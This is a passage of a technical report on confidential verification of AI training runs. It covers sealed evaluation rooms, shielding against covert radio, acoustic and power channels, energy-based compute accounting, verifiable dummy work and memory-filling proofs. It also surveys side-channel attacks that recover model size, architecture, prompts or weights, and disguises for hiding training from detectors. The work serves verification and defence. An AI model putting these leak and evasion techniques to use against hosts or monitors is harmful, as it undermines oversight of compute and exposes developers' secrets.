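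Retrying failed jobs inside the sealed room would allow a much lower quota. At Meta's failure rate, a rerun on all three clusters has a 0.7 percent chance of a hardware failure. If the environment silently repeats each failed job once, the chance that any of the 375 jobs fails twice is about 2 percent. The parties could then investigate every missing verdict. A rigged device could still leak information through its first fault, but that fault could immediately expose it.

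This calculation covers only random hardware failures. A software bug, or a difference in rounding between the clusters, would produce the same disagreement on every attempt. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for false alarms beforehand and to agree on an investigation procedure that can tell a technical error from malice.

### Shielding, filters and jamming

A device that can't signal through the output fibre might use radio, sound or the power cable. MIRI's survey of such channels includes an experiment in which ordinary computer memory transmitted 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Purpose-built transducers have sent 17 million bits per second by ultrasound through 6 centimetres of steel.

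The Shannon–Hartley theorem limits how fast any such channel can carry information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B the width of the frequency band in hertz, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. Engineers usually express the ratio S/N in decibels (dB), and each 10 dB is a factor of ten. The defender can weaken the signal with shielding and filters or add noise with a jammer.

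MIRI calculates, using Shannon's capacity formula, that limiting a radio band 1 gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires a signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, or −62 dB). Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz, but this is harder to achieve around AI racks, which need openings for air, power cables and cooling water.

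MIRI's target is far too loose for the evaluation environment, where a few bits can matter. Limiting the same radio band to one bit per rerun would require an S/N of about −130 dB. An enclosure with 100 dB of shielding would provide most of that, and jamming would have to provide much of the rest unless the device's transmitter was very weak.

A jammer normally stops the defender's own sensors from picking up signals too. MIRI proposes "look-through" jamming, in which the sensors either take readings during brief, unpredictable pauses in the jamming or subtract the jamming signal, whose exact shape the defender knows. Ordinary radios have reduced a known signal by 39 dB by subtracting it. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method for this purpose, and Cankaya lists a hardware test among the open problems.

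Blocking sound requires different barriers. MIRI suggests leaving air between the racks and mounting them on vibration isolators. Cooling pipes can also carry sound out, so the water could fall through open air into a tank, which breaks the column of water carrying the sound.

Metal enclosures block fast radio signals far better than slowly changing magnetic fields. In one experiment that MIRI cites, a computer sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away by varying the load on its processor. A training job also varies the load, even when nobody is trying to send a signal. Magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance, so the guarded area should extend well beyond the enclosure.

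### The unresolved power supply

A filter on the supply line, which Cankaya's design leaves open, can remove fast signals but must pass the mains current at 50 or 60 hertz. MIRI reports that commercial filters typically pass frequencies up to the kilohertz range. With a band of 10 kilohertz and a signal as strong as the noise, one cable can carry 10,000 bits per second. Jamming could cut this to tens of bits per second, but the cable could still carry tens of thousands of bits or more over a 1.8-hour job.

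Filters do not hide the footprint itself. In the earlier example, power drops every 66 seconds, and a band only 0.02 hertz wide is enough to follow that rhythm. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the formula gives a capacity of 0.13 bits per second, or about 880 bits over the job, far more than needed to reveal the model's size.

Other machines on the same supply line add noise, which protects the job from a power company that meters the whole data centre. By the same formula, limiting the leak to one bit over all 375 reruns would require random swings about 270 times as large as the environment's own. If the three clusters together drop by 150 kilowatts at each step, the rest of the site would have to vary by about 40 megawatts. A very large data centre might vary that much, but a neutral facility that runs mainly verification jobs would not.

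The parties could instead keep the room's total power constant. Heaters inside the room would use whatever power the computers didn't, and batteries or capacitors would cover the fraction of a second before the heaters responded. The heat leaving the room would then also be nearly constant. This is a form of padding, but a heater doesn't have to imitate training and can't affect the rounding of the results. The heaters would have to run between jobs too, or the meter would show when each job began and ended.

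The verifier also has reason to worry about the power supply. An attacker can make a chip miscalculate by briefly disturbing its voltage, and Lee and colleagues list this among the physical attacks that defeat TEEs. A prover who controlled the supply could try this on the verifier's cluster, so both parties would need to inspect the equipment.

### Encrypted machines in someone else's building

A prover that can't guard the site might rely on TEEs to keep the operator from reading its data. The Gemini pilot in *Double Blind Evals* used a single H100 in Google's own cloud. Google owned the model and operated the machine, so by watching the footprint it could have learned about the evaluators' secret prompts, such as their total length, but nothing new about the model. A verification job in a third party's cloud would expose the model owner instead. The pilot's next milestone is to use clusters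 of many machines and mask the model's architecture.

In *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, describes a system he designed for evaluators who need to examine a model's internal calculations. It combines TEEs with a standard interface for taking measurements inside the model and a controlled exit that limits how much information evaluators can extract. The system has three possible layouts, which divide trust differently between the parties. According to the paper, the TEE technology is ready for use, but the measurement interface still has to be built and tested.

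Pour Demain has since tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight H200 chips. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the protected version ran 33 to 38 percent slower, mostly because of how the measuring software issues instructions to the chips. They also warn that even the size of a model's weights can be highly sensitive. A controlled exit wouldn't hide that size from the host. Eight H200s together have about 1.1 TB of memory, so a host who knew that the model used one byte per parameter could conclude that it had fewer than 1.1 trillion parameters. TEEs also have side-channel weaknesses.

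### Unbuilt hardware and too many sites

Nobody has built the whole evaluation environment. Cankaya and colleagues say that even their gateway needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. But they argue that most of the parts exist. Other researchers have removed hidden messages from network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already use similar devices to record trades. Speed matters less at the exit of an evaluation environment, where a verdict may take up only a few bytes.

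However, the system may still be insecure even if each part works. Cankaya notes that an attacker can build a replica of the environment and practise on it in secret. The prover can test a replica too, but it has to find every weakness, while the verifier needs only one that it can exploit unnoticed. People with access are also a risk, which Cankaya would reduce by having guards and inspectors of different backgrounds watch one another.

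The risk of a serious leak grows with the number of sites. If each site independently had a 1 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would be 3 percent with three sites and 39 percent with 50. Building fewer sites reduces this risk, but then the prover's records have to leave its own data centres, and the operator of the shared site can measure the job. One breach there could also expose several developers. Cankaya prefers to keep the records inside the prover's facilities but leaves open which arrangement governments would accept as secure.

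## The view that resource use should stay visible as evidence

Padding and shielding hide a job's resource use from everyone, including the verifier. This removes useful evidence, because a prover can forge records far more easily than it can train a model without using energy, memory and time. With a trusted meter, the verifier can compare what the machines consumed with what the prover says they did.

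The argument for keeping resource use visible comes from research on monitoring whole data centres for undeclared training. Nobody appears to have made it in print for confidential training checks in particular.

Dummy work strengthens this case because it keeps chips busy without producing anything the verifier can check. In the fixed-budget example, a rerun that needs 1.8 hours occupies 64 H100s for 7.4 hours. Over 375 reruns, the dummy work adds up to 1.9 × 10^23 operations, about a third of what it took to train Chinchilla. The padding works only if observers can't tell dummy work from real work, but then the verifier can't rule out that some of the capacity was used to train another model.

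This objection is much stronger if provers may pad jobs on their ordinary servers than if they may do so only in an evaluation environment, where the verifier's own devices also take part in the job. A cluster of 64 H100s at 40 percent utilisation performs about 8 × 10^23 operations a year, or 8 percent of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, dummy work that took up 10 percent of the time would leave about 1.2 × 10^26 operations a year unexplained, or 12 times the threshold.

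### Matching consumption to declared work

Baker and colleagues call this kind of comparison "compute accounting" and describe three ways to work out how much of a data centre's computation went to the declared jobs.

The first is to count chip-hours. Each declared job explains the number of chip-hours it would need if it ran efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

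The 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which accounts for 3.5 million H100-hours if the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation. An honest prover that achieved only 40 percent would have used 4.4 million hours and couldn't account for 0.9 million of them. The verifier can't just assume a lower utilisation, because an efficient prover would then have spare hours that appeared to be accounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient provers to improve, possibly with compensation.

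The second way is to estimate the number of operations from power measurements. However, if a program recomputes activations and the verifier allows only 6 operations per parameter per token instead of 8, a quarter of the legitimate work looks unexplained. The agreement would therefore have to limit how much recomputation a prover may do.

The third way is to compare power use and network traffic over time with what is expected from the declared job, and count only the hours that match.

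Padding interferes with all three. Baker and colleagues warn that code with many unnecessary instructions could undermine compute accounting, since a prover could declare calculations that it never ran. They want verifiers to use a compiler and an AI model that reads code to look for unused calculations, and they expect this to be harder than their other defences against inflated declarations. A program padded with dummy multiplications for confidentiality would fail this inspection unless the parties had agreed on an exception.

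Cankaya proposes a similar check called resource accounting. The verifier would simulate how much memory, memory bandwidth and computing capacity the declared jobs should use, then compare the simulation with the number of tokens the machines generated or the gradients they computed. Cankaya gives few details because other researchers have yet to publish their work on the method.

Network records support the same reasoning. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if the verifier confirms enough randomly chosen records, the prover would not have had the time or the free hardware to run hidden jobs as well. But this holds only if the confirmed work accounts for most of the machines' time, and in the padded reruns genuine work accounts for only a quarter of it.

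### How much work a power meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far a verifier could rely on energy measurements. Their main result is a limit called β, the largest amount of undeclared work that a verifier with a power meter can't rule out. It is expressed as a share of the work the machine could do in the same time using the declared number format.

If honest work can cost anywhere between r_low and r_high per operation, the verifier has to accept any reading up to the top of that range. If the work actually cost r_low, the difference is energy that undeclared work could have used. This gives a first limit:

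β ≤ h(r_high − r_low)/c + b

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up, c is the least energy an undeclared operation could need, and b accounts for uncertainty about overhead power. Undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which gives a second limit:

β ≤ (1 − h)γ

The factor γ is greater than 1 if undeclared work could use a faster number format than the declared work. β is the smaller of the two limits.

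For declared 16-bit work on an A100, r_low and r_high are the 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules given earlier. The lowest energy use for undeclared work was 0.51 picojoules, b was about 0.26 and γ was 2. As h grows, the first limit rises and the second falls. They meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16, the worst-case figure given earlier.

This is an upper bound because it sets every unknown quantity to its least favourable value at once, and a real machine may not be able to combine them all. To find out how much of the gap was real, Kimpson and colleagues built two runs with matching energy use, one of which contained undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity. That run passed the verifier's energy test, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Both figures assume that the meter is accurate and that some other check, such as re-execution, has confirmed that the declared work ran in its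 declared format.

The bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy per operation, measured by re-executing the declared work | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two transformer workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
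| The chip was active throughout, which narrows the range of overhead power | 0.059 |

Over a full day, a β of 0.059 would correspond to about 1.4 hours of work at the chip's peak speed. But the lower figures depend on conditions that a verifier can't yet meet. Re-execution helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed during the original run, which no deployable method can establish. Without that knowledge, β stays close to 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that energy per operation differs by only 0.05 picojoules between the prover's and the verifier's hardware. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might occur between chips from different manufacturers, β would be 0.54. The third row relies on an assumption about what a violator would want to compute.

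The measurements came from a counter built into the chip. An external meter would also pick up power conversion and cooling, which would increase the uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues tested only one model of chip and give no bound for a data centre with many chips.

### Recognising declared work by its pattern

Changes in power over time can show what kind of work is running, but total energy leaves them out. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned how the current behaved during the declared work (generating text, reading prompts and idling) and flagged anything that differed.

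The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the test used a small model with 168 million parameters and did not include an operator who adapted to the detector.

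The results also depended on the quality of the reference recordings. When the recordings included no idling, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. If the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarms.

Two of the five disguises were padding and irregular step timing, so a prover who used either to protect its secrets could set off the same alarm as a violator. A fixed footprint would cause less trouble than random padding, because the parties could record the padded job once and use the recording as the reference for every model. But a job could match the reference even if its supposed dummy computation did useful work, because a match would show only that the job drew the usual current.

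### What visible readings reveal about an honest prover

A meter's imprecision also protects honest provers, because many different workloads produce the same energy reading. Suppose an observer knows a job's total energy, number format, overhead power and number of tokens, but knows the energy per operation only to within the A100's twofold range. The observer could then separate models with 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters into about 10 sizes. This reveals about 3.3 bits, the same as grouping the models into size classes that each double the last.

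This protection is weaker for a verification job, because an observer can calibrate the agreed program on models of known size. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3 percent. With an error of 3 percent either way, the observer could distinguish 115 model sizes, which amounts to 6.8 bits of information. This estimate is rough because it applies results from simple matrix multiplications to a whole training job, and the prover's secret training code would add uncertainty. A full power trace would reveal more than the total. Cankaya mentions an AI inspector that used a chip's power, memory and other readings to classify jobs by model size.

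Re-execution and calibration both replace a wide range of possible energy figures with a measured value, which is why re-execution lowers β and calibration exposes the model. So if the verifier receives the readings directly, better protection against hidden work means less confidentiality for honest provers. The comparison also requires the number of declared operations, from which the verifier would learn the product of model size and training data before seeing any meter readings.

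### Sending readings only to a sealed checker

The verifier needs to know whether consumption matches the declaration, but doesn't need to see either figure. The meters could send their readings over a one-way fibre into the evaluation environment, which already has access to the prover's records. The machines there would count the declared operations, re-execute a sample, predict the energy use and report only whether the reading fell within an agreed tolerance of that prediction.

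This removes much of the conflict, because the sealed checker can use details that the prover would never give the verifier. It could use the actual numbers being multiplied, the training code and any trustworthy record of clock speed. Each of these would make hidden work easier to detect without revealing more about the model to anyone outside.

Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server could count active chip-hours, though more detailed measurements would need meters closer to the chips. In their proposal, inspectors would examine the logs only on site and under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could open a random sample of meters to check for hidden functions, and seals or tamper-proof cases would protect the meters from the owner.

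If heaters keep the room's total power constant, as in the design described earlier, the meter has to sit between the heaters and the machines so that it can still measure the power used by the computation. Its readings would stay in the room.

A verifier who could choose the tolerance for each test could narrow down the energy step by step, as with chosen stretch lengths. Seven well-chosen tests could identify one of the 115 sizes, so the parties should fix the tolerance and the measurement period in advance. A sealed checker also doesn't protect against a site operator who installs a separate meter, so the job still needs shielding or padding against outsiders. The checker is also only as good as its prediction of how much energy the declared work should use, and Baker and colleagues list making that prediction among the open research problems.

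### Dummy work that a verifier can check

If a job does need padding, the parties can choose dummy work that leaves evidence. Both sides would contribute to a random seed, as in the network gateway. The program would use the seed to generate matrices, multiply them and record a hash of each result. Afterwards the sealed checker would repeat a random sample of the multiplications and compare the hashes.

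Because the numbers are random, the results cannot be used to train a model. A prover who skipped the multiplications to do something else could not supply the right hashes. Nobody appears to have built this for training checks, but the sampling formula from the start of the audit still applies. In the padded example, 1 percent of the dummy work is 1.9 × 10^21 operations, as much as 11 genuine reruns. If the prover had skipped that much, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If each check repeated one second of the cluster's work, all 300 would take five minutes on a cluster of the same size.

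Random matrices also help make dummy work look real. In the A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues, multiplying random numbers used about as much energy as multiplying numbers chosen to imitate those in a working model.

The verifier must not learn which parts of the job were dummies. In the example, three quarters of the padded job is dummy work. If the verifier saw whether each of 300 random samples was real or dummy, it could estimate the real share as 25 percent, give or take 2.5 percentage points, and so know the amount of real work to within about 10 percent. The checker therefore has to test real and dummy parts alike and report a single result for the whole job.

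Correct hashes show that the dummy work took place, but they do not rule out other work alongside it. Chips running at 40 percent utilisation could in principle do more than twice as much work in the same time. The parties would need efficient dummy work, a tight deadline or a meter reading to limit how much other work could have run.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of work that is easy to check. It uses a verifiable delay function, a calculation that has to proceed one step at a time but comes with a short proof of the result. In this version, the calculation repeatedly squares a large number. Running many such chains at once fully occupies a graphics chip, and the verifier can check the proofs in batches, without sampling. But squaring large numbers is a very different task from training, so a power trace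 might show which one the chip is running. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that such challenges run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

### Filling the spare memory

Memory is the clearest case where one measure can serve both confidentiality and verification. If random data fills all the memory that a job leaves free, an observer can't tell how much the job uses. If the verifier can also confirm that the random data is there, the prover has no free memory for an undeclared model.

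samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports experiments with such a method at the engineering company Amodo Design. The verifier sends a seed, from which the machine computes a long series of values, each by hashing some of the earlier ones, and writes them into its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. A machine that had used the space for something else would have to recompute the missing values, which takes too long. In the tests, a processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the assumed time limit of one millisecond, while recreating one missing value required at least 65,536.

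The machine has to compute many more values than it keeps to make the stored ones this hard to recreate. Filling 130 gigabytes with the first design would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into chunks that the machine can fill in parallel made the method much faster.

| What the machine fills | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of one GB200 compute tray, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on an H200 server |
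| The same system with 15 TB of disks | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from one 1 TB drive |
| A whole rack with 500 TB, using random data sent by the verifier | 2 to 3 hours | Calculated for a link of 400 gigabits per second |

Cankaya gives similar estimates of tens of minutes for the memory and hours for the disks in a group of connected servers. Disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. The drive in Amodo's test should have written 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. An evaluation environment without permanent storage, like the one Shavit proposed, would avoid this delay.

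The method leaves a small gap because the operating system and drivers need some memory, which samdorey expects to total less than 1 gigabyte. The machines also have to fill everything at once, since data could otherwise move between devices during the test. To rule out help from a neighbouring server, the verifier has to measure response times very precisely. Cankaya estimates that reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds and reading another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds, but knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish them.

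These experiments erase a machine that is otherwise idle. In a training check, the random data would have to share the memory with the job, and the verifier could learn the model's size from how much of the memory passed its challenges. If the parties reserve memory for the largest permitted job, as in a fixed budget, the verifier could challenge only the memory outside the reserve, and the sealed checker would test the unused part of the reserve.

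*notes on software based compute usage verification* goes further and proposes keeping memory full throughout monitoring, with audits so close together that a machine has little time for anything else. The author calls the protocol very brittle and warns that it may contain major errors. It isn't clear whether it would still work if the machine could move data to its main processor or disks. A version that allows useful computation during monitoring depends on cryptographic methods that would add an enormous amount of work. The author doubts that software is the best answer and suggests a simpler arrangement in which American and Chinese technicians set up each machine together in a shared data centre.

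## How accurately observers have recovered such secrets in experiments

How much protection a verification job needs depends on how precisely observers can work out its inputs in practice. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a confidential training check. In the closest experiments, observers estimated the amount of computation in small training runs, identified models from a list of known ones, or distinguished training from other work. Most of these experiments used a single chip, and many involved inference rather than training.

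### Estimating the amount of training

The most relevant target is the total number of operations, because it reveals the product of model size and amount of training data. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes an attempt to estimate this number on two V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. A script trained transformers in 88 configurations that differed in width, number of layers, sequence length, batch size and other settings. The estimator had no access to the code and used readings that the chips report to software on the same machine: power draw, the share of time memory was active and the amount of data sent between the chips.

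The researcher calibrated the estimator on two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 200 random splits. A linear formula based on all three readings had a median error of 15.1 percent. With power alone the error was 12.9 percent, so the other two readings made the estimates worse. A small neural network that also used the job's duration reduced the error to 10.4 percent.

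Even with an error of that size, an observer would still learn a lot in the earlier example, where the verifier reruns 100 steps of a 70-billion-parameter model. An observer who knew the parameter count from the checkpoint transfer would estimate that the rerun used between 358 and 442 million tokens, compared with the true figure of 400 million. The estimated batch size would be 3.6 to 4.4 million tokens. If the verifier reran 1 percent of the training, the estimate for the whole run would be 13.4 to 16.6 trillion tokens, compared with the true figure of 15 trillion.

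The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a single-board computer with a small graphics chip. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports a mean error of 4.5 percent across 21 configurations, but in 59 percent of the random splits, at least one configuration had an error above 10 percent.

The V100 test was closer to a verification job than its small hardware suggests. All 88 configurations came from one script, so the researcher had in effect calibrated on a known program and only had to infer its dimensions. An observer of an agreed verification program would be in much the same position. Re-execution is harder to calibrate for because the prover's training code is secret.

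The models were tiny by current standards. Each V100 held a complete copy of the model in 16 GB of memory, which fits at most about a billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Newkirk and colleagues estimated energy use for models of up to 175 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the link between energy and computation holds for larger models. But they started from a known job, while an observer has to infer the job from the energy it used.

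The researcher also tried to fool the V100 estimator. The most effective disguise raised the median error to about 25 percent, and the largest underestimate was 41 percent. Unusually large batches caused some of the worst errors, while limiting the chips' power made no real difference. Six-second pauses led the monitoring program to count one job as four.

These tricks would do little to help a prover hide the size of a rerun. The rerun has to repeat the recorded batches, so the prover can't change the batch size for the check. Pauses would confuse only an observer who didn't know the pieces belonged to one job.

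### Picking a model from a list

Power and temperature can reveal details of a model's architecture, at least if the observer already has recordings of the candidate models. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded both about seven times a second for two minutes while trained transformers ran inference on an A40, another NVIDIA data-centre chip. The readings came from the chip's own sensors, which an ordinary user could query even from a separate partition of the chip.

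The researchers trained a classifier on 80 recordings of each model and tested it on 20 others. For nine models they had built, it always gave the right number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens in parallel. Four of those models had 16 heads but different numbers of layers, and the classifier gave the right number of layers for 96.25 percent of their recordings. It identified the right model family in 89 percent of cases on average for eight public language models with up to about 3 billion parameters, and in 84.75 percent for eight vision models. Running a matrix multiplication on the same chip hardly affected the results for the language models.

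Such percentages mean little without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues argue that an observer's success should be measured by how much it beats the best guess from prior knowledge. Four of the eight language models in *Energon* belong to the T5 family, so someone who always answered "T5" would be right half the time. The classifier also told the two models from Meta apart every time, but that reveals only one bit. Even identifying one model out of nine perfectly reveals at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. That is about as much as disclosing which of ten size classes a job belongs to, if each class is twice the size of the one before.

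A bigger limitation is that the test recordings came from the same models as the training recordings. An observer would not have training recordings of a developer's unreleased model.

Earlier experiments recovered architectures in other ways, mostly from older and simpler types of network. In the *Leaky DNN* attack of 2020, the observer's program shared a graphics chip with a model in training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that delays as the chip switched between programs revealed the architecture and layer dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that newer chips often disable the counters used in such attacks or restrict them to administrators.

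Also in 2020, Hu and colleagues recovered architectures from traffic on a graphics chip's memory bus, as Kimpson and colleagues recount. Maia and colleagues did the same in 2022 from the magnetic field around the chip's power cable, without needing any software on the machine. The *DeepTheft* attack of 2024 used power readings from ordinary processors.

Some attacks recover the weights themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *BarraCUDA*, which used electromagnetic emissions from NVIDIA chips to recover the weights of convolutional layers, a type common in image recognition. Leaking weights would harm a prover far more than leaking the model's size, but the attack requires detailed signals that a power meter on a rack wouldn't capture.

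### What encrypted memory leaves visible

A TEE prevents the host from reading a job's memory, but the host still schedules the job and shares hardware with it. AMD, Intel and Arm each offer a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine but leaves application developers to prevent some leaks. The table shows what a host can observe. Its entries come from Zhang and colleagues, except those on Intel's performance counters, which come from Lou, Chen and colleagues' *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*.

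| What the host can observe | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 4-kilobyte blocks of memory the job uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activity in the shared cache, in units of 64 bytes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes in the encrypted contents of memory | Yes, but AMD plans to hide them on Zen 5 | No | No |
| The processor's performance counters | Yes, but AMD plans to hide them on Zen 5 | No | Depends on the platform |

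Performance counters record events inside a processor, such as completed instructions and cache accesses. Lou and colleagues ran inference on 30 widely used neural networks in an encrypted virtual machine on an AMD server processor while the host read four counters. A program trained on earlier recordings of the same networks then recovered their layer sequences with 90.5 percent accuracy.

The researchers also tested a defence that inserts random extra instructions inside the virtual machine. It cut the accuracy of such attacks from over 90 percent to 2 percent, which is close to guessing. Like random delays, the defence might become less effective over an audit with hundreds of similar jobs.

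Zhang and colleagues tested three data-analysis programs on AMD's encrypted machines, none of which trained a model. One let customers run their own queries on protected data. A malicious customer could write a query that passed data to a cooperating host at 497 kilobits per second. At that rate, copying the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 13 days. In a verification job, the prover inspects the program beforehand and could refuse one that contained such a channel.

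On Intel's version, a host can recover text that a language model is processing. Before the model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens by looking up pieces in a dictionary, usually on the main processor. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues followed these lookups from the host and reconstructed users' prompts from a single recording. On average, the reconstructions were 91.5 percent similar to the original prompts for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent for Gemma 3.

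This leak threatens any verification job that reads text inside a TEE, such as a test of a model on secret questions. Re-execution can avoid it if the prover supplies batches already converted to tokens, but the earlier problem with the model's token table would remain. Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokenizer whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, but a longer text would presumably still take longer to process.

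*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied a matrix-multiplication unit in recent Intel server processors. The unit powers down in stages when idle, so an operation that normally takes 50 clock cycles can take 20,000 after a pause. A program on the same processor core could time its own multiplications to find out whether a model had just used the unit. The researchers used this to infer, with 100 percent accuracy, which expert a mixture-of-experts model had chosen and, with 81 percent accuracy, whether an input had been in a transformer's training data.

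Kalyanapu and colleagues saw the same delays with SGX, an older Intel TEE. Their attacks all targeted inference, and large training jobs do most of their multiplications on separate graphics chips. An observer would also have nowhere to run the timing program in an evaluation environment with no outside programs on its processors. The risk is greater for checks that run on the main processor of a shared machine.

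Protection on graphics chips has similar gaps. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that confidential computing leaves advanced physical and side-channel attacks out of scope. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their results to NVIDIA, the company replied that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Disabling telemetry would stop other users from reading the sensors, but a site operator could still measure power use with a meter on the power cable.

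None of these experiments tried to estimate the size of a large model, but some of the same signals could help a host do so. Hornetz and colleagues explain that a host can track memory in blocks of 2 megabytes as well as 4 kilobytes. If an 840 GB checkpoint passed through main memory without reusing any blocks, it would fill about 400,000 of the larger ones, which the host could count without decrypting anything.

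### Telling training from other work

Several recent experiments tested only whether an observer could tell if a chip was training a model. That is at most one bit of information, and observers of a verification job would already know it. The experiments are still informative because some involve larger models, several chips or deliberately disguised workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) made the largest collection of recordings for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, with 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop model to servers with eight B200s. In 152 of these runs, they trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a method that spreads each model across several chips. Once a second, they read nine values that the chips report to software, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic between the chip and the rest of the machine.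 Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier in response. The 20 families of disguise included mixing training with inference, reserving memory in advance and slowing the chips. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left each family in turn out of its training data. Accuracy on the omitted families averaged 92.2 percent, even with disguises that exploited knowledge of earlier versions of the classifier. But accuracy fell below 90 percent for five families, and ranged from 43 to 87 percent on the hardest workloads.

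Most improvised disguises left enough of the original pattern to identify training, so a prover can't assume that some idle time or extra memory will hide a job just because it changes the readings. A fixed budget would have to meet a stricter test, in which an observer can't tell jobs of different sizes apart even after studying many examples.

Rahman and Tajdari's readings include the memory in use on each chip, which sets an upper limit on the number of parameters. They describe the readings as privacy-preserving because weights, training data and hyperparameters are left out. Cankaya mentions an AI inspector, developed by Hausenloy and Li, that estimated model size from similar readings. A monitoring system could therefore expose the size of a developer's model even if the system was designed only to detect training.

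*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that power recordings from one model family can help identify training in another. On a single chip, a monitor built only from recordings of Llama training runs rated Qwen training runs as similar, but rated inference and the training of an image model as clearly different. This helps a monitor recognize the training of unfamiliar language models, but it also suggests that their power patterns are similar, which could make individual models harder to tell apart.

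For whole data centres, the evidence comes from simulation. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for the rhythm of training steps in a facility's total power and tracks that rhythm as it drifts. With at least two power readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

Of eight disguises in the simulation, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same loss.

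A similar method might count the steps in a verification job, at least at a neutral facility where few other machines share the meter. The prover couldn't respond by varying the work per step, because the recorded batches determine that work.

### How far the results carry over

The published evidence on training across several chips is still limited. It includes the estimates from two V100s, the recordings from servers with up to eight chips and the simulated data centre. None of these experiments estimated the size of a frontier model from its footprint.

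A rerun on 64 chips would be larger than any of the real jobs, but not necessarily harder to measure. If each chip's power varied independently, the random percentage variation in the total would be an eighth of that in a single chip. Communication delays and faults affect many chips at once, so they wouldn't average out this way. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the jobs that ran on several chips were among the easiest to classify, with detection rates of at least 99.6 percent.

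An observer of a verification job would also face fewer unknowns than observers did in most of these experiments. Mohammadi and colleagues list variable input sizes, different number formats, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling as sources of noise. The parties to a training check agree on the hardware and the verification program, which removes much of this uncertainty. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study has a similar advantage because it can run the program on its own machines beforehand and record how different inputs affect the measurements.

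Repeated recordings also help the observer. If a classifier is right 89 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five recordings will be right about 99 percent of the time. An audit could provide hundreds of recordings. However, some mistakes would recur in every recording, and more recordings would not correct them. This could happen if the secret model closely resembled another model on the observer's list.

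An observer can estimate an unreleased model's size more easily than identify its architecture. To estimate size, the observer can run the program on models of several known sizes and interpolate. Many architectures, however, have the same number of parameters. A transformer with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 has about as many weights as one with 20 layers and a width of 16,384, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Both would use similar total computation and memory. A detailed power trace might distinguish them, but the evidence for this comes mainly from small models whose traces the observer had already recorded.

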